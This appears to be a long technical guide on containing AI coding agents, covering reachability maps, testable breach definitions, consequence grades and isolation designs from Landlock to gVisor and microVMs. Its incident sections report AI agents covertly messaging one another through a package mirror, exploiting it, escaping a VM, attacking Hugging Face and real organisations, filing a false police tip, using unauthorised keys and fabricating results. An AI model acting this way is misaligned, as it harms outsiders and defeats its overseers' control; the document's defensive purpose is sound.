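This procedure is a breadth-first search. A system's number is the fewest other systems an attacker must compromise before code in the sandbox can act on it. This is one less than the number of arrows on the shortest path from the sandbox to that system.

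#### A worked example

Suppose a company runs agents in containers and has written "no internet access" in its threat model. The company hosts the AI model itself, alongside the harness. A firewall blocks every connection from the sandboxes to the internet. The agents install software from a package mirror, which downloads any package it doesn't already hold. The mirror also has a login to the cloud control service, which it uses to add disk space when it runs low. Programs can also use that service to start machines and change firewall rules.

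| System | Arrows lead to | Number, starting from sandbox A |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox A | Package mirror, harness | Start |
| Package mirror | Both sandboxes, public internet, cloud control service | 0 |
| Harness | Both sandboxes, secrets store | 0 |
| Sandbox B | Package mirror, harness | 1 |
| Secrets store | Harness | 1 |
| Cloud control service | Public internet | 1 |
| Public internet | Package mirror | 1 |

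The firewall blocks sandbox A from connecting directly to the internet, so the diagram has no arrow from one to the other. But if code in sandbox A compromises the mirror, it can use the mirror's internet connection. It can also reach sandbox B, which installs whatever the mirror delivers.

The company could disconnect the mirror from the internet and have staff copy approved packages onto it. That raises the internet's number only to 2, because a compromised mirror could still log in to the cloud control service and open a new route. If the company also removes that login, no path to the internet remains in the drawing. Sandbox B stays at 1 because both sandboxes still use the same mirror and harness.

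Replacing the containers with virtual machines would help only with the host kernel, which the drawing omits for simplicity. It would not change any number in the table.

The numbers also assume that a system passes nothing on until somebody compromises it, and that systems fail independently. The first assumption would fail if the company switched to an outside model provider with web search enabled. An agent could then send queries to the internet without compromising anything, because the harness and the provider would forward them as part of their normal work. As for the second, if two systems each have a 5% chance of compromise in a year, the chance of losing both is 0.25% when they fail independently, but close to 5% when one password opens both.

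### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face started from a similar layout. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The agents ran mainly on an internal research model, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each run had its own container and no direct internet access. Packages came from an internal mirror running JFrog's Artifactory.

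OpenAI's technical report lists the risks its network controls were meant to address, including uncontrolled outbound traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and poor visibility into what a model did on the network. All of these concern traffic leaving the sandbox. OpenAI had introduced the mirror partly to reduce such traffic, but the list does not include the risk that agents might take over the mirror itself.

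#### The missed warnings

Many research workloads used the same login for the mirror. In May, agents began using that shared login to leave one another notes on the mirror. This required no software flaw, so permitted access connected sandboxes that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Later that month, some agents reached the internet through a flaw in the mirror. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the notes and cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents used a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of the mirror.

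The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the mirror as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A drawing like the one above would have given them a strong reason to stop it, because the mirror separated the agents from the internet.

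The agents' heavy use crashed the mirror on 4 July, and responders then found the takeover. They rebuilt the mirror, removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and they went on to exploit more flaws in the mirror, which still sat between the sandboxes and the internet.

The following day, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its test container. It tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, so it got out through the mirror instead. An agent that could send the mirror the same requests from inside its container might not have needed to escape the container first.

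*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new message board, all of them meant to be isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had noticed one another because the mirror's cache showed what others were downloading. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI had unknowingly given many agents a reason to look for another way to pass.

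#### The third parties

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet helped them get in. According to OpenAI (2026), agents also used exposed credentials to access four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes a further foothold, an unsecured program belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Modal's own platform was not compromised.

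An inventory limited to OpenAI's own systems would have missed all of these victims. If the code can reach the public internet, it can also reach badly secured servers and any account whose password has leaked, so the inventory should include them.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, after an alert about agents attacking its internal systems, OpenAI found that it was linked to the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, those agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

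#### What a stronger sandbox would not have supplied

OpenAI now requires high-risk and untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. It removed Artifactory from the research container environment, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that sandboxes can still reach. Further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits. These network changes follow a design rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that compromising one workload or one supporting service must not by itself give access to the internet.

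Only the first of these changes strengthens the sandbox itself. The second network layer, the separate logins and the removal of the mirror are changes outside it. A stronger sandbox might well have prevented the container breakout of 9 July. But the agents left notes and attacked the mirror by sending it requests over a connection they were allowed to use, and they could have sent the same requests from a virtual machine.

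It might not have protected OpenAI's internal systems either. On 19 July, agents exploited a published kernel flaw to escape a container belonging to Artifactory, rather than one of their own sandboxes. Supporting services therefore need their own isolation and patching.

Choosing a sandbox also doesn't settle how to respond to an alert. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning, and estimates that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

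A claim of "no internet access" proved false again in September 2026, when an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of name lookups, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, and it has since blocked the route at two independent layers. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a reviewer had acknowledged an alert, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central system that can halt a job within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

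### NVIDIA's controls

NVIDIA's red team has published three required and six recommended controls for coding agents. Most of them directly shorten the list of what the code can reach.

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known-good destinations | Required | Code could otherwise send data out or give an attacker a remote connection |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Required | Other programs automatically run or trust some of the files there |
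| Block writes to agent configuration files, wherever they are | Required | Hooks, skills and local tool servers often run outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Those files contain secrets and help an attacker explore the machine |
| Sandbox the whole code editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Many products confine only shell commands and leave other tools unconfined |
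| Use virtualization to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's | Recommended | A flaw in a shared kernel can give code control of the whole machine |
| Ask the user again each time an action would break a rule | Recommended | A saved approval for a harmless action may later let a harmful one through |
| Supply only the secrets each task needs | Recommended | An attacker who controls the agent then gets those secrets and no others |
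| Delete or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Old code, secrets and tools make a break-in more valuable |

NVIDIA recommends virtualization but doesn't require it. The three required controls target the simple attacks its team has seen in practice, and lightweight isolation is enough to enforce them. It makes sense to apply them before adding a stronger boundary, but they don't make that boundary unnecessary. NVIDIA still prefers full virtualization wherever agents run arbitrary code.

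NVIDIA recommends that the operating system enforce the restrictions. A harness can inspect a command before running it but cannot control the programs that the command starts, so an attacker can use an approved tool to call a forbidden one. Operating system rules apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

The later tests support focusing on the network. Where developers had set tight network limits, the red team had to work entirely through the agent, which made its attacks slower and less reliable. But OpenAI's incident shows a weakness in any list of approved destinations. Most such lists would include a package mirror, so a team should check what each approved destination can itself reach.

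### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

Network limits don't fully protect a secret that is already inside the sandbox. NVIDIA's testers got credentials through the chat window from agents that could not send data out over the network. They led the agents, one plausible request at a time, to print what they could access.

It is more reliable to keep the secret where the agent can't read it. A credential proxy, a small program outside the sandbox, can hold the real credential. The agent sends the proxy a request without a credential. The proxy checks the request against a list of permitted operations, adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the reply. Alternatively, a token broker can issue a token that covers one task and expires soon afterwards. The agent may be able to read this token, but a thief would have little time to use it and could do little with it.

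In the pull request example, suppose the maintainer's access token is in the sandbox. The inventory line would read "write to all her repositories, from any computer, until she revokes the token". With a proxy, it might read "push to one review branch, through the proxy, during this session". The agent can still push bad code to that branch, because the proxy checks only whether the operation is permitted, not the quality of the code.

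The proxy also becomes a node in the drawing, with an arrow from the sandbox. If one proxy holds the credentials for every project, compromising it exposes all of them, so it is in much the same position as OpenAI's mirror. Giving each session its own proxy, with only that session's credentials, limits the damage. Hawk's ban on mounted secrets has an exception of this kind. METR lets the network proxy for a single run read its own secret.

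The maintainer still has to follow the arrow out of the review branch. If pushing to that branch triggers the build service, and the service holds the release-signing keys, the agent can reach those keys by editing a workflow file, even though they were never in the sandbox. By the earlier entry, that would raise the contributor from level 2 to level 3. The maintainer can prevent this by having the build service run review branches without the keys.

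## Define a breach and grade its consequences

The breaches field lists the events that would count as failure. Some are escapes, in which code defeats the isolation to gain control or read data outside the sandbox. Many others involve no escape, such as an agent emailing a customer list to a stranger over an approved connection while the sandbox works as designed.

### Write each breach so that somebody can test it

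A useful breach definition describes an event that a tester can check for, such as "Code in one sandbox reads another customer's file." The tester can put a marked file in one customer's sandbox, run code in another's, and look for the mark in the output. "The sandbox is secure" is no use here because it doesn't specify what would prove it wrong.

*Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, a guide to arguing from evidence that software is trustworthy, requires claims that people can demonstrate and judge true or false. A breach statement negates such a claim, which here would be that no code in one sandbox can read another customer's file. Even a hundred failed attempts would only make the claim more believable, because a single successful read would still refute it.

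A breach definition is more useful if it describes the outcome and leaves the method open. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip, its instructions listed forbidden actions, including submitting "anything destructive", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. People could argue about whether a false tip is destructive. The definition "The agent adds or changes a record on a website outside the test" would have covered both the tip and the messages that OpenAI's agents posted on a wiki.

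For the pull request, the maintainer might write:

- Code from the pull request reads a file outside the project folder.
- The session pushes to any branch except the review branch.
- The session sends data to an address that is not on the approved list.
- A test run leaves behind a file that a later session loads.

### Which breaches isolation can affect

| Class | Example | Does the choice of isolation affect it? |
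|---|---|---|
| Control of the host | Code in the sandbox runs a command on the host | Yes |
| Another tenant's data | Code in one sandbox reads or changes another customer's file | Yes if the route is a shared machine, no if it is a shared service |
| Leak through a permitted connection | A customer record leaves through an approved address | No |
| Misuse of the agent's own credentials | The agent's token changes a project unrelated to the task | No |
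| Persistence | A file from one session changes what a later session does | Very little, unless the code escapes |
| Resource exhaustion | One job doubles other customers' response times for five minutes | Partly |
| Side channels | Code infers another customer's key from timing on a shared processor | Partly |
| Harm to outsiders | The agent changes a record on a stranger's website | Only if the code must escape to get there |
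| Corrupted results | An agent obtains the answers to its test | Only if the answers are behind the boundary |

Leaks and misused credentials need controls other than isolation. Podala Narasimha repeats an observation popularised by the programmer Simon Willison, that serious harm usually requires three things in one session: untrusted input, access to something sensitive, and a way to send data out or change something. A team can limit the damage by removing any one of these, without changing the isolation.

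Maiti describes a healthcare company that runs nine agents and uses gVisor to contain harmful shell commands. Credential exposure, outbound traffic and database access have the same "critical" rating in Maiti's threat model, but the company handles credentials with a proxy and traffic with a list of approved destinations. The list offers limited protection because some of the agents are allowed to contact Slack and Telegram, where an attacker can also have an account.

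Whether a breach's effects persist depends mostly on what the operator deletes. Podala Narasimha warns that a sandbox reused for several users can carry contamination from one session to the next. The risk applies equally to virtual machines and containers, and to an agent's saved notes wherever they are stored.

Isolation only partly protects against resource exhaustion. gVisor's *Security Model* leaves this protection to cgroups, the Linux feature that limits how much processor time and memory a group of processes can use. A virtual machine usually starts with a fixed amount of memory, which helps, but one customer's machine can still slow down another's disk or network. Neither kind of isolation limits what the agent spends on model calls.

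A side channel is an unintended signal, such as how long an operation takes, from which one program can infer another's data. gVisor's developers say that native, sandboxed and virtualized code may all exploit side channels in the hardware. They cite a processor flaw that can expose one virtual machine to another when both run on the same core. Putting customers on separate physical machines prevents them from sharing a processor. If they do share one, patching the host and its firmware reduces the exposure.

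Code can harm outsiders even when the sandbox has no flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the Claude models that attacked three real organisations during testing needed only an open internet connection and basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. In the most serious case, they reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. A virtual machine would not have closed the internet connection. In the Philadelphia case, the agent used a public form in the ordinary way. Police found no unauthorised access to their systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

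Corrupted results are easy to leave out of a breach definition because nothing appears to break. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that searched for exposed API keys and used them without permission to look for a company's earnings figures. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports a case from October 2025 in which a model under test couldn't find a source to cite, so it uploaded a file to a public host and tried to cite that. Stronger isolation would not have made either answer honest. It can help when the answers to a test are stored on the host or in another sandbox, although keeping them off the machine is simpler.

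### How gVisor defines its own breaches

The gVisor project publishes a ranked list of what it counts as a security issue. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* gives ten types, from most to least severe:

| Type | What the code does | Crosses the sandbox boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | Runs on the host | Yes |
| HostLeak | Reads host files that it should not see | Yes |
| Exfil | Sends data out in a way the configuration was meant to prevent | Yes |
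| Lateral | Runs in another sandbox on the same host | Yes |
| HostDoS | Disrupts the host, for instance by crashing its kernel | Yes |
| PeerDoS | Disrupts other sandboxes on the same host | Yes |
| InternalEsc | Gains administrator powers in its own sandbox | No |
| InternalRead | Reads what only that sandbox's administrator should | No |
| SelfDoS | Crashes its own sandbox | No |
| Integrity | Ends up with corrupted data because gVisor behaves differently from Linux | No |

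Each report also states what the attacker controlled at the start, on a seven-point scale from incoming network traffic to the entire host. If an attacker with administrator powers in one sandbox reads files in another, gVisor classifies it as "SandboxRoot / Lateral". This practice is worth copying because reading another customer's file is a much worse finding if the code began as an ordinary user than if it began with control of the host.

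The exclusions are at least as useful as the ranking. The gVisor project generally assigns a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, only if the issue crosses the sandbox boundary, the attacker did not control the sandbox's configuration, and the same thing would not happen in a sandbox without gVisor. If nobody set limits, one job starving another of processor time doesn't count. A flaw in gVisor's user-space kernel doesn't count as an escape by itself, because the attacker would still have to get through a second layer of Linux restrictions.

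Under gVisor's policy, reading a host file is a vulnerability if code in the sandbox finds a way to read any file on the host, but the same read is intended behaviour if someone configured the sandbox to include that file's folder. The company running the sandbox may well disagree. The policy notes that some managed services, such as one of Google's, enforce their own configuration rules and may accept a report that gVisor would reject.

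A team that adopts gVisor still has to define the breaches that the project's list leaves out, including leaks through permitted connections. The team may also want to rank breaches in a different order. gVisor's list ranks reading the host's files above reaching another sandbox, but on a service where the host holds only system software, other customers' sandboxes are the more valuable target. Data corruption is last on the list but might come first for a team running a database.

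### Four consequence grades

The consequences field records how bad each breach could be, on a scale that follows whose data and systems are at stake.

| Grade | Consequence | Usual FIPS 199 impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of disposable data, such as a temporary copy | Low |
| 2 | Loss or exposure of one user's data or credentials | Low or moderate |
| 3 | Harm to other tenants or to production systems | Moderate or high |
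| 4 | Irreversible harm, or harm to outsiders | High if the harm is severe, otherwise any level |

"Irreversible" means serious harm that no backup, new password or payment can put right. A looser definition would put every leak in grade 4, because a leak can't be undone once a stranger has read the file. Outsiders are people and organisations with no connection to the service, such as the Philadelphia police.

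The last column refers to FIPS 199, a standard for US federal agencies that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2004 as *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*. Impact is low if the adverse effect is limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. At moderate impact, an organisation can still perform its primary functions, but much less effectively. At high impact, it can't perform one or more of them, or people may die or suffer life-threatening injuries.

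An agency rates each type of information separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, in the form:

*SC* = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

*SC* stands for security category. A system that holds several types of information takes the highest rating among them for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which NIST calls the high-water mark. In one of NIST's examples, a purchasing system holds contract information rated moderate, moderate and low, and routine administrative information rated low in all three, so the system is rated moderate, moderate and low. A session's possible impact likewise rises to that of the most sensitive thing it holds, but under Biba's rule its trust level falls to that of the least trusted thing it reads.

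NIST also requires agencies to protect system information, such as password files, to the same level as the most sensitive user information on the system. For an agent, this means a credential should have the same grade as the worst thing somebody could do with it. One user's token is grade 2 only if it gives access to nothing beyond that user's data.

The grades don't match the FIPS 199 levels exactly because FIPS 199 measures the size of the harm, mainly to the organisation and to individuals. The step from grade 2 to grade 3 marks where harm spreads from one user to others, which is often where isolation matters. The 2004 definitions also cover outsiders less. A later version for national security systems, which appears in NIST's glossary entry for *high impact*, adds harm to "other organizations".

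Even minor harm to outsiders belongs in grade 4, because outsiders haven't agreed to the risk, and the team can't restore their systems or necessarily see the damage. Claude models attacked three organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had noticed. To separate minor from severe harms within the grade, a team can write the FIPS 199 level beside it, such as "4, low" for a nuisance form and "4, high" for a hospital's records. The most severe harms include the widespread environmental damage and public health risks to other people that CERT/CC lists under *human impact*, a scale for judging software vulnerabilities.

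### Grading three breaches

**A command deletes the files in the agent's workspace.** This is grade 1 if the workspace is a copy and the original is elsewhere. It is grade 2 if the workspace held the only copy of a user's notes from the past week. Backups bring it back to grade 1, provided someone notices in time. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and the user first opens the folder 40 days after the deletion, the backups no longer contain her notes.

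**Code in one sandbox reads another customer's file.** This breach is at least grade 3, even if it affects only one other customer. Fast detection can't undo the read, but it may limit how many files the code reads. The contents determine whether the breach rises to grade 4. A leaked diagnosis is more serious than a leaked password, for example, because the patient can't change it. Maiti points out that in US healthcare such a disclosure is also a reportable breach, and people must be notified within 60 days.

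Attempts to reverse a leak tend to be incomplete. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside websites, according to The Indian Express' *From Australia's Medicare to US government websites*. Most had since been removed, and OpenAI was asking the hosts to remove the rest. Removing an image doesn't retrieve any copies that visitors saved.

**Code from the pull request uses the maintainer's token to push outside the review branch.** This breach is grade 2 if the token gives access only to her own experimental projects. It is grade 3 if the token can change the version that the project releases, because that puts production at risk. It becomes grade 4 once strangers install the altered release.

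The grade for a bad release can depend on how quickly the maintainer detects it, because she can withdraw it before anyone downloads it. She may have little time, since strangers installed the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI even though it was online for only about an hour.

Teams should grade consequences using the detection times they actually achieve, which range from minutes to months. OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent contacting an outside chatbot within 15 minutes, and a reviewer began looking three minutes later. Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip and another nine to tell the police. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it. It made the payment on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September.

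Notification can add further delay. An OpenAI agent gained access to internal files of Australia's Medicare statistics service in June. OpenAI says it discovered this in mid-August, but did not notify the government until 10 September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. An affected organisation can't change passwords or fix the flaw until it knows about the breach, so the estimate should also include the time to notification.

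A team can also lower a grade by making actions easier to undo. Podala Narasimha recommends that agents propose changes through pull requests where possible, since these come with a review, a history and a way to roll back.

### Keep the worst consequence apart from its likelihood

The grade records the worst credible consequence, assuming the breach has happened. A separate entry records how likely the breach is. NIST also assesses impact first. *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (Radack, 2004) explains that the security category defines the maximum impact a breach could have and gives agencies a starting point for choosing controls. Agencies adjust those controls for specific threats and costs, and determine the remaining risk later.

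Likelihood and consequence need separate entries partly because they change at different speeds. A patch or a new model can change the likelihood overnight, while the consequence stays the same until somebody changes what the code can reach. A single combined score would also make a rare disaster look like a frequent nuisance. The expected-loss calculation used later to choose the isolation needs both figures.

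A mistaken belief about likelihood can also hide a severe consequence. Anthropic observed after its three incidents that a test environment containing only fictional companies may appear low-risk, since nothing in it is real. "Code in the test attacks a real company" is grade 4, however improbable it seems, even though the environment would be grade 1 if graded by its contents. If the team had written "unlikely, because there is no internet access" beside the grade 4, the entry would have shown which assumption to check.

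One objection to this method is that it inflates every grade. With enough imagination, an assessor can find a way for any agent with a shell to cause a catastrophe, and if every row is graded 4, the grades don't help anyone decide where to spend money.

The word "credible" prevents some of this. A consequence is credible if the team can trace each step from the breach to the consequence through the inventory of what the code can reach, without assuming a second, unrelated breach. Deleting a temporary folder doesn't lead to a stolen customer database this way, so it stays at grade 1. If too many entries still share a grade, the team can subdivide it. *RA-2 Security Categorization*, in NIST's catalogue of controls, allows this for organisations that find three impact levels too coarse.

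The objection still partly holds for agents with open internet access or broad credentials, because almost anything they do could credibly harm an outsider. But their high consequence grades are justified. Closing the internet connection or narrowing the credentials would lower these grades, while a stronger sandbox would leave most of them unchanged.

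## What each kind of isolation stops and what it leaves you trusting

For breaches that isolation can affect, how much a stronger sandbox helps depends on which components lie between the agent's code and the host. Prasakis draws two boundaries around a sandbox, one facing the host and one facing the internet and other machines. The designs below differ almost entirely at the host boundary. Whichever design a team chooses, network rules have to protect the boundary facing the internet and other machines.

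We can compare the designs by tracing a file read from the program to the disk and back when an agent runs `cat README.md` in each of them. The output is always the same, but different components handle the request, and any of them may contain a flaw.

### Operating-system policies

An operating-system policy leaves `cat` running as an ordinary process on the host. It makes a system call to open the file, and the kernel checks the user's normal permissions and then the policy's extra rules for sandboxed processes. If both allow the read, the host kernel's filesystem code and disk driver fetch the data, just as they would without the policy.

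On Linux, Landlock restricts which paths a process may read or write, and seccomp restricts which system calls it may make. Bubblewrap gives the process its own view of the filesystem, built from a list of permitted folders, so a key stored outside those folders has no path in that view. On macOS, Seatbelt restricts both file access and network connections.

Linux needs both Landlock and seccomp because a seccomp filter can't read file names. It receives only the system call's number and raw arguments, and a file name is passed as an address in memory. A supervising program could look up the name at that address, but another part of the sandboxed program might change it before the kernel reads it. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a sandbox for agent code, avoids this problem by leaving all path rules to Landlock. It sends a supervisor only the decisions that depend on what the program is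 doing, such as where a connection leads. If a user turns on Sandlock's reversible file changes, the supervisor also handles reads, because it may have to return the session's edited copy of a file instead of the original.

To compromise the host, an attacker needs only one flaw in how the host kernel handles any system call that the policy permits. gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes code confined this way as one system call away from compromising the host. Wang and Zheng trust the host kernel, the supervisor and the program that runs the agent, and they exclude kernel flaws, side channels and deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources from their threat model.

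The code also shares the machine with everything else the developer runs, so a gap in the policy can matter as much as a kernel flaw. Under Landlock, a file already open when the rules take effect stays readable. An old kernel may also not support all the rules. Sandlock refuses to start in that case, and it's worth checking whether other tools do the same or run with a weaker policy.

Prasakis leaves open whether Seatbelt is weaker than a virtual machine, because the answer depends on the threat model. The two may protect the host about equally well against an agent that only makes mistakes or uses what it finds, but their protection differs against someone who can exploit a kernel flaw.

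Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an AWS tool that adds rules about behaviour. The tool uses Seatbelt to force an agent's commands, scripts, tool calls and network traffic through checkpoints that share one history. A rule can then block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a customer file, which isolation alone can't do. But if the configuration grants the agent direct access to the file, only the operating system checks the read, and the read never enters the history. Without direct access, the agent has to use Strands Box's own shell or Python interpreter, which applies the rules. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that these interpreters are complex code that users must trust, and that a bug in them could let an agent bypass the policy.

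### Containers

In a container, `cat` is still a process on the host, and its system call goes to the host kernel. A seccomp filter first checks that the container may make this call. The kernel then looks up the path in the container's own file tree, because Linux namespaces give each container a separate view of files, processes and network connections. Control groups, or cgroups, cap the container's use of resources. Linux also divides the administrator's powers into about forty capabilities. A container normally keeps only some of them, so its administrator account can't, for example, load code into the kernel. After these checks, the host's filesystem code and disk driver fetch the data as they would for any other process.

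shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) calls namespaces "visibility walls, not security boundaries". They hide the host's other files but offer no protection against a flaw in the kernel that implements them. Docker's default filter blocks 40 to 50 of roughly 340 system calls, so about 300 remain open. gVisor's developers point out that a filter general enough for most programs has to permit most of the kernel's functions. A narrower one is hard to write for an agent because nobody knows in advance which programs it will run.

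Neighbouring containers share the kernel's network code, file caches and memory allocator, so one flaw in any of these can expose every container on the machine. Code can also escape through the container runtime, which sets up each container. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that the runtime often runs as a privileged user on the host. Docker's president, Mark Cavage, says in Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026) that the company's containers weren't designed for the level of isolation agents need. He was promoting Docker's newer microVM product, but the design of containers supports his claim.

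Some common settings make a container much weaker:

- **Privileged mode** removes the seccomp filter, the restrictions on capabilities and the separation from host devices. Developers sometimes turn it on to build a second sandbox inside the container. shayon.dev argues that the result can be weaker than an ordinary container.
- **Host networking** removes the separate network view, so code can reach services that listen only on the host itself.
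- **A mounted host directory** is open to the code with whatever access the mount grants. If the mount includes Docker's control socket, the code can start new containers with any settings, which amounts to control of the host.

### Language runtimes

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that can't make system calls themselves. A WebAssembly program can calculate and use its own block of memory, but for anything else it has to call a function that the runtime supplies. If a developer compiles `cat` to WebAssembly, the program calls the runtime's file function to read a file. The runtime checks that the file is in a permitted folder, then makes the system call. If the runtime supplies no file function, the program can't read any files.

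V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, offers similar isolation. It can run many "isolates" in one process, each with its own memory. JavaScript has no built-in way to read a file, so the application around V8 has to provide one.

To escape, an attacker must find a flaw in the runtime, such as a missing memory check, or in one of the functions it supplies. Either flaw may give the attacker control of the runtime's process and all its permissions, and that process can make system calls to the host kernel unless the operator has sandboxed it too. Tenants that share a process are even more exposed, because a V8 flaw may let one read another's memory without any further step. Side channels are also harder to prevent inside one process, which is partly why Chrome puts different websites in separate processes.

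Each function the operator adds enlarges the attack surface, and one that runs shell commands on the host would make the runtime's protection pointless. Agents often need such a function, because they build and test projects with whatever programs those projects use. A post on shayon.dev first described WebAssembly as unsuitable for arbitrary code, but later added a correction from Simon Willison that Python support had gone further than the post had suggested. Pyodide, for example, is a WebAssembly version of Python that supports packages such as NumPy and pandas. According to InfoQ (2026), Cloudflare runs agent code in containers and offers isolates for lighter workloads. Lighter workloads such as short scripts and calculations seem a sensible use for runtimes.

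### gVisor

gVisor runs ordinary Linux programs but keeps their system calls away from the host kernel. The same read now takes five steps:

1. `cat` makes a system call to open the file, and gVisor intercepts it before the host kernel can carry it out.
2. The Sentry, gVisor's user-space kernel, looks up the path in its own version of the sandbox's filesystem.
3. The Sentry sends a request to the Gofer, a separate process that manages the container's files. The Gofer opens the file and returns a file descriptor, which gives access to that one open file.
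4. The Sentry reads from the descriptor with a system call of its own, which has to pass a strict seccomp filter.
5. The host kernel fetches the data, and the Sentry copies it into `cat`'s memory.

The Sentry handles some calls without using the host's version of the function. When a program requests its process ID, for example, the Sentry returns a number from its own table, and the host has no process with that number.

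To escape, an attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry and then exploit a separate flaw in the host kernel. The Sentry's filter permits only about 70 host system calls, by shayon.dev's count, and none of them starts a program. The Sentry also has an empty filesystem, so taking it over doesn't give the attacker a path to the host's files. gVisor's developers wrote the Sentry from scratch in Go, which prevents most memory errors. It shares no code with Linux, so a flaw in how Linux handles a system call is unlikely to appear in the Sentry too. The Gofer has slightly more privileges than the Sentry, so it belongs on the list of trusted components.

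Neighbouring sandboxes still share the host kernel, though they reach it only through their own Sentries and Gofers. They may also share storage. Google Cloud warns that storage drivers and filesystem code such as ext4 run outside the sandbox, and that an exploit in a storage driver can compromise the whole machine. An agent that only reads and writes files could in principle attack this code.

gVisor leaves side channels and resource exhaustion to the host, and the project also excludes attacks on whatever starts the sandbox. For example, gVisor can't help if someone tricks the container manager into starting a container without it. It also doesn't separate programs within one sandbox from each other, so its developers advise giving each customer their own sandbox.

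#### Settings that weaken gVisor

By default, gVisor uses its own network code, Netstack, and the Sentry needs at most three host system calls to send and receive packets. Gudger (2020), in *gVisor Networking Security*, describes an alternative that uses the host's network code for speed. It lets the Sentry make 15 more system calls, including some that create file descriptors. The default filter forbids those because they make file-based attacks possible. Gudger strongly cautions against changing the default unless Netstack won't work. However, the sandboxed program can't choose the exact arguments of a host call in either mode, so the alternative is much stronger than an ordinary container.

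The directfs option has a similar effect on files. It lets the Sentry open them without going through the Gofer each time, but gives the Sentry more access to the host. A team should check whether its installation uses this option.

### MicroVMs

A microVM is a virtual machine that its designers have stripped down to start quickly. Each one has its own kernel, so most of the read takes place inside the guest:

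1. `cat` makes a system call to the guest kernel. If the file is already in the guest's cache, the guest kernel returns it and the host does nothing.
2. Otherwise the guest kernel works out which disk blocks hold the file, writes a request into memory and signals a virtual disk.
3. The processor stops running the guest and gives control to KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines.
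4. KVM passes the signal to the virtual machine monitor, an ordinary program on the host that imitates the guest's hardware.
5. The monitor reads the blocks from a file on the host and puts them in the guest's memory. The guest then continues.

KVM relies on processor features such as Intel's VT-x. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* (Weissman, Eisenbarth and colleagues) explains that KVM adds a guest mode to Linux so that the guest's code can run on the processor at nearly full speed. The processor also keeps the guest out of the host's memory.

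An attacker who fully controls the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine, so a team should assume that hostile code already controls that kernel and not count it as a barrier. To escape, the attacker needs a flaw in the monitor's emulated devices, in KVM or in the processor.

Firecracker, the monitor AWS built for its Lambda service, emulates only five devices, according to its project page. When Firecracker launched, LWN put it at around 50,000 lines of Rust, compared with well over a million lines of C for QEMU, a general-purpose monitor. According to Browserbase, a company that sells browsers for agents, each Firecracker process runs a single microVM. One thread takes commands from the operator, another emulates the devices, and each of the guest's processors has its own thread.

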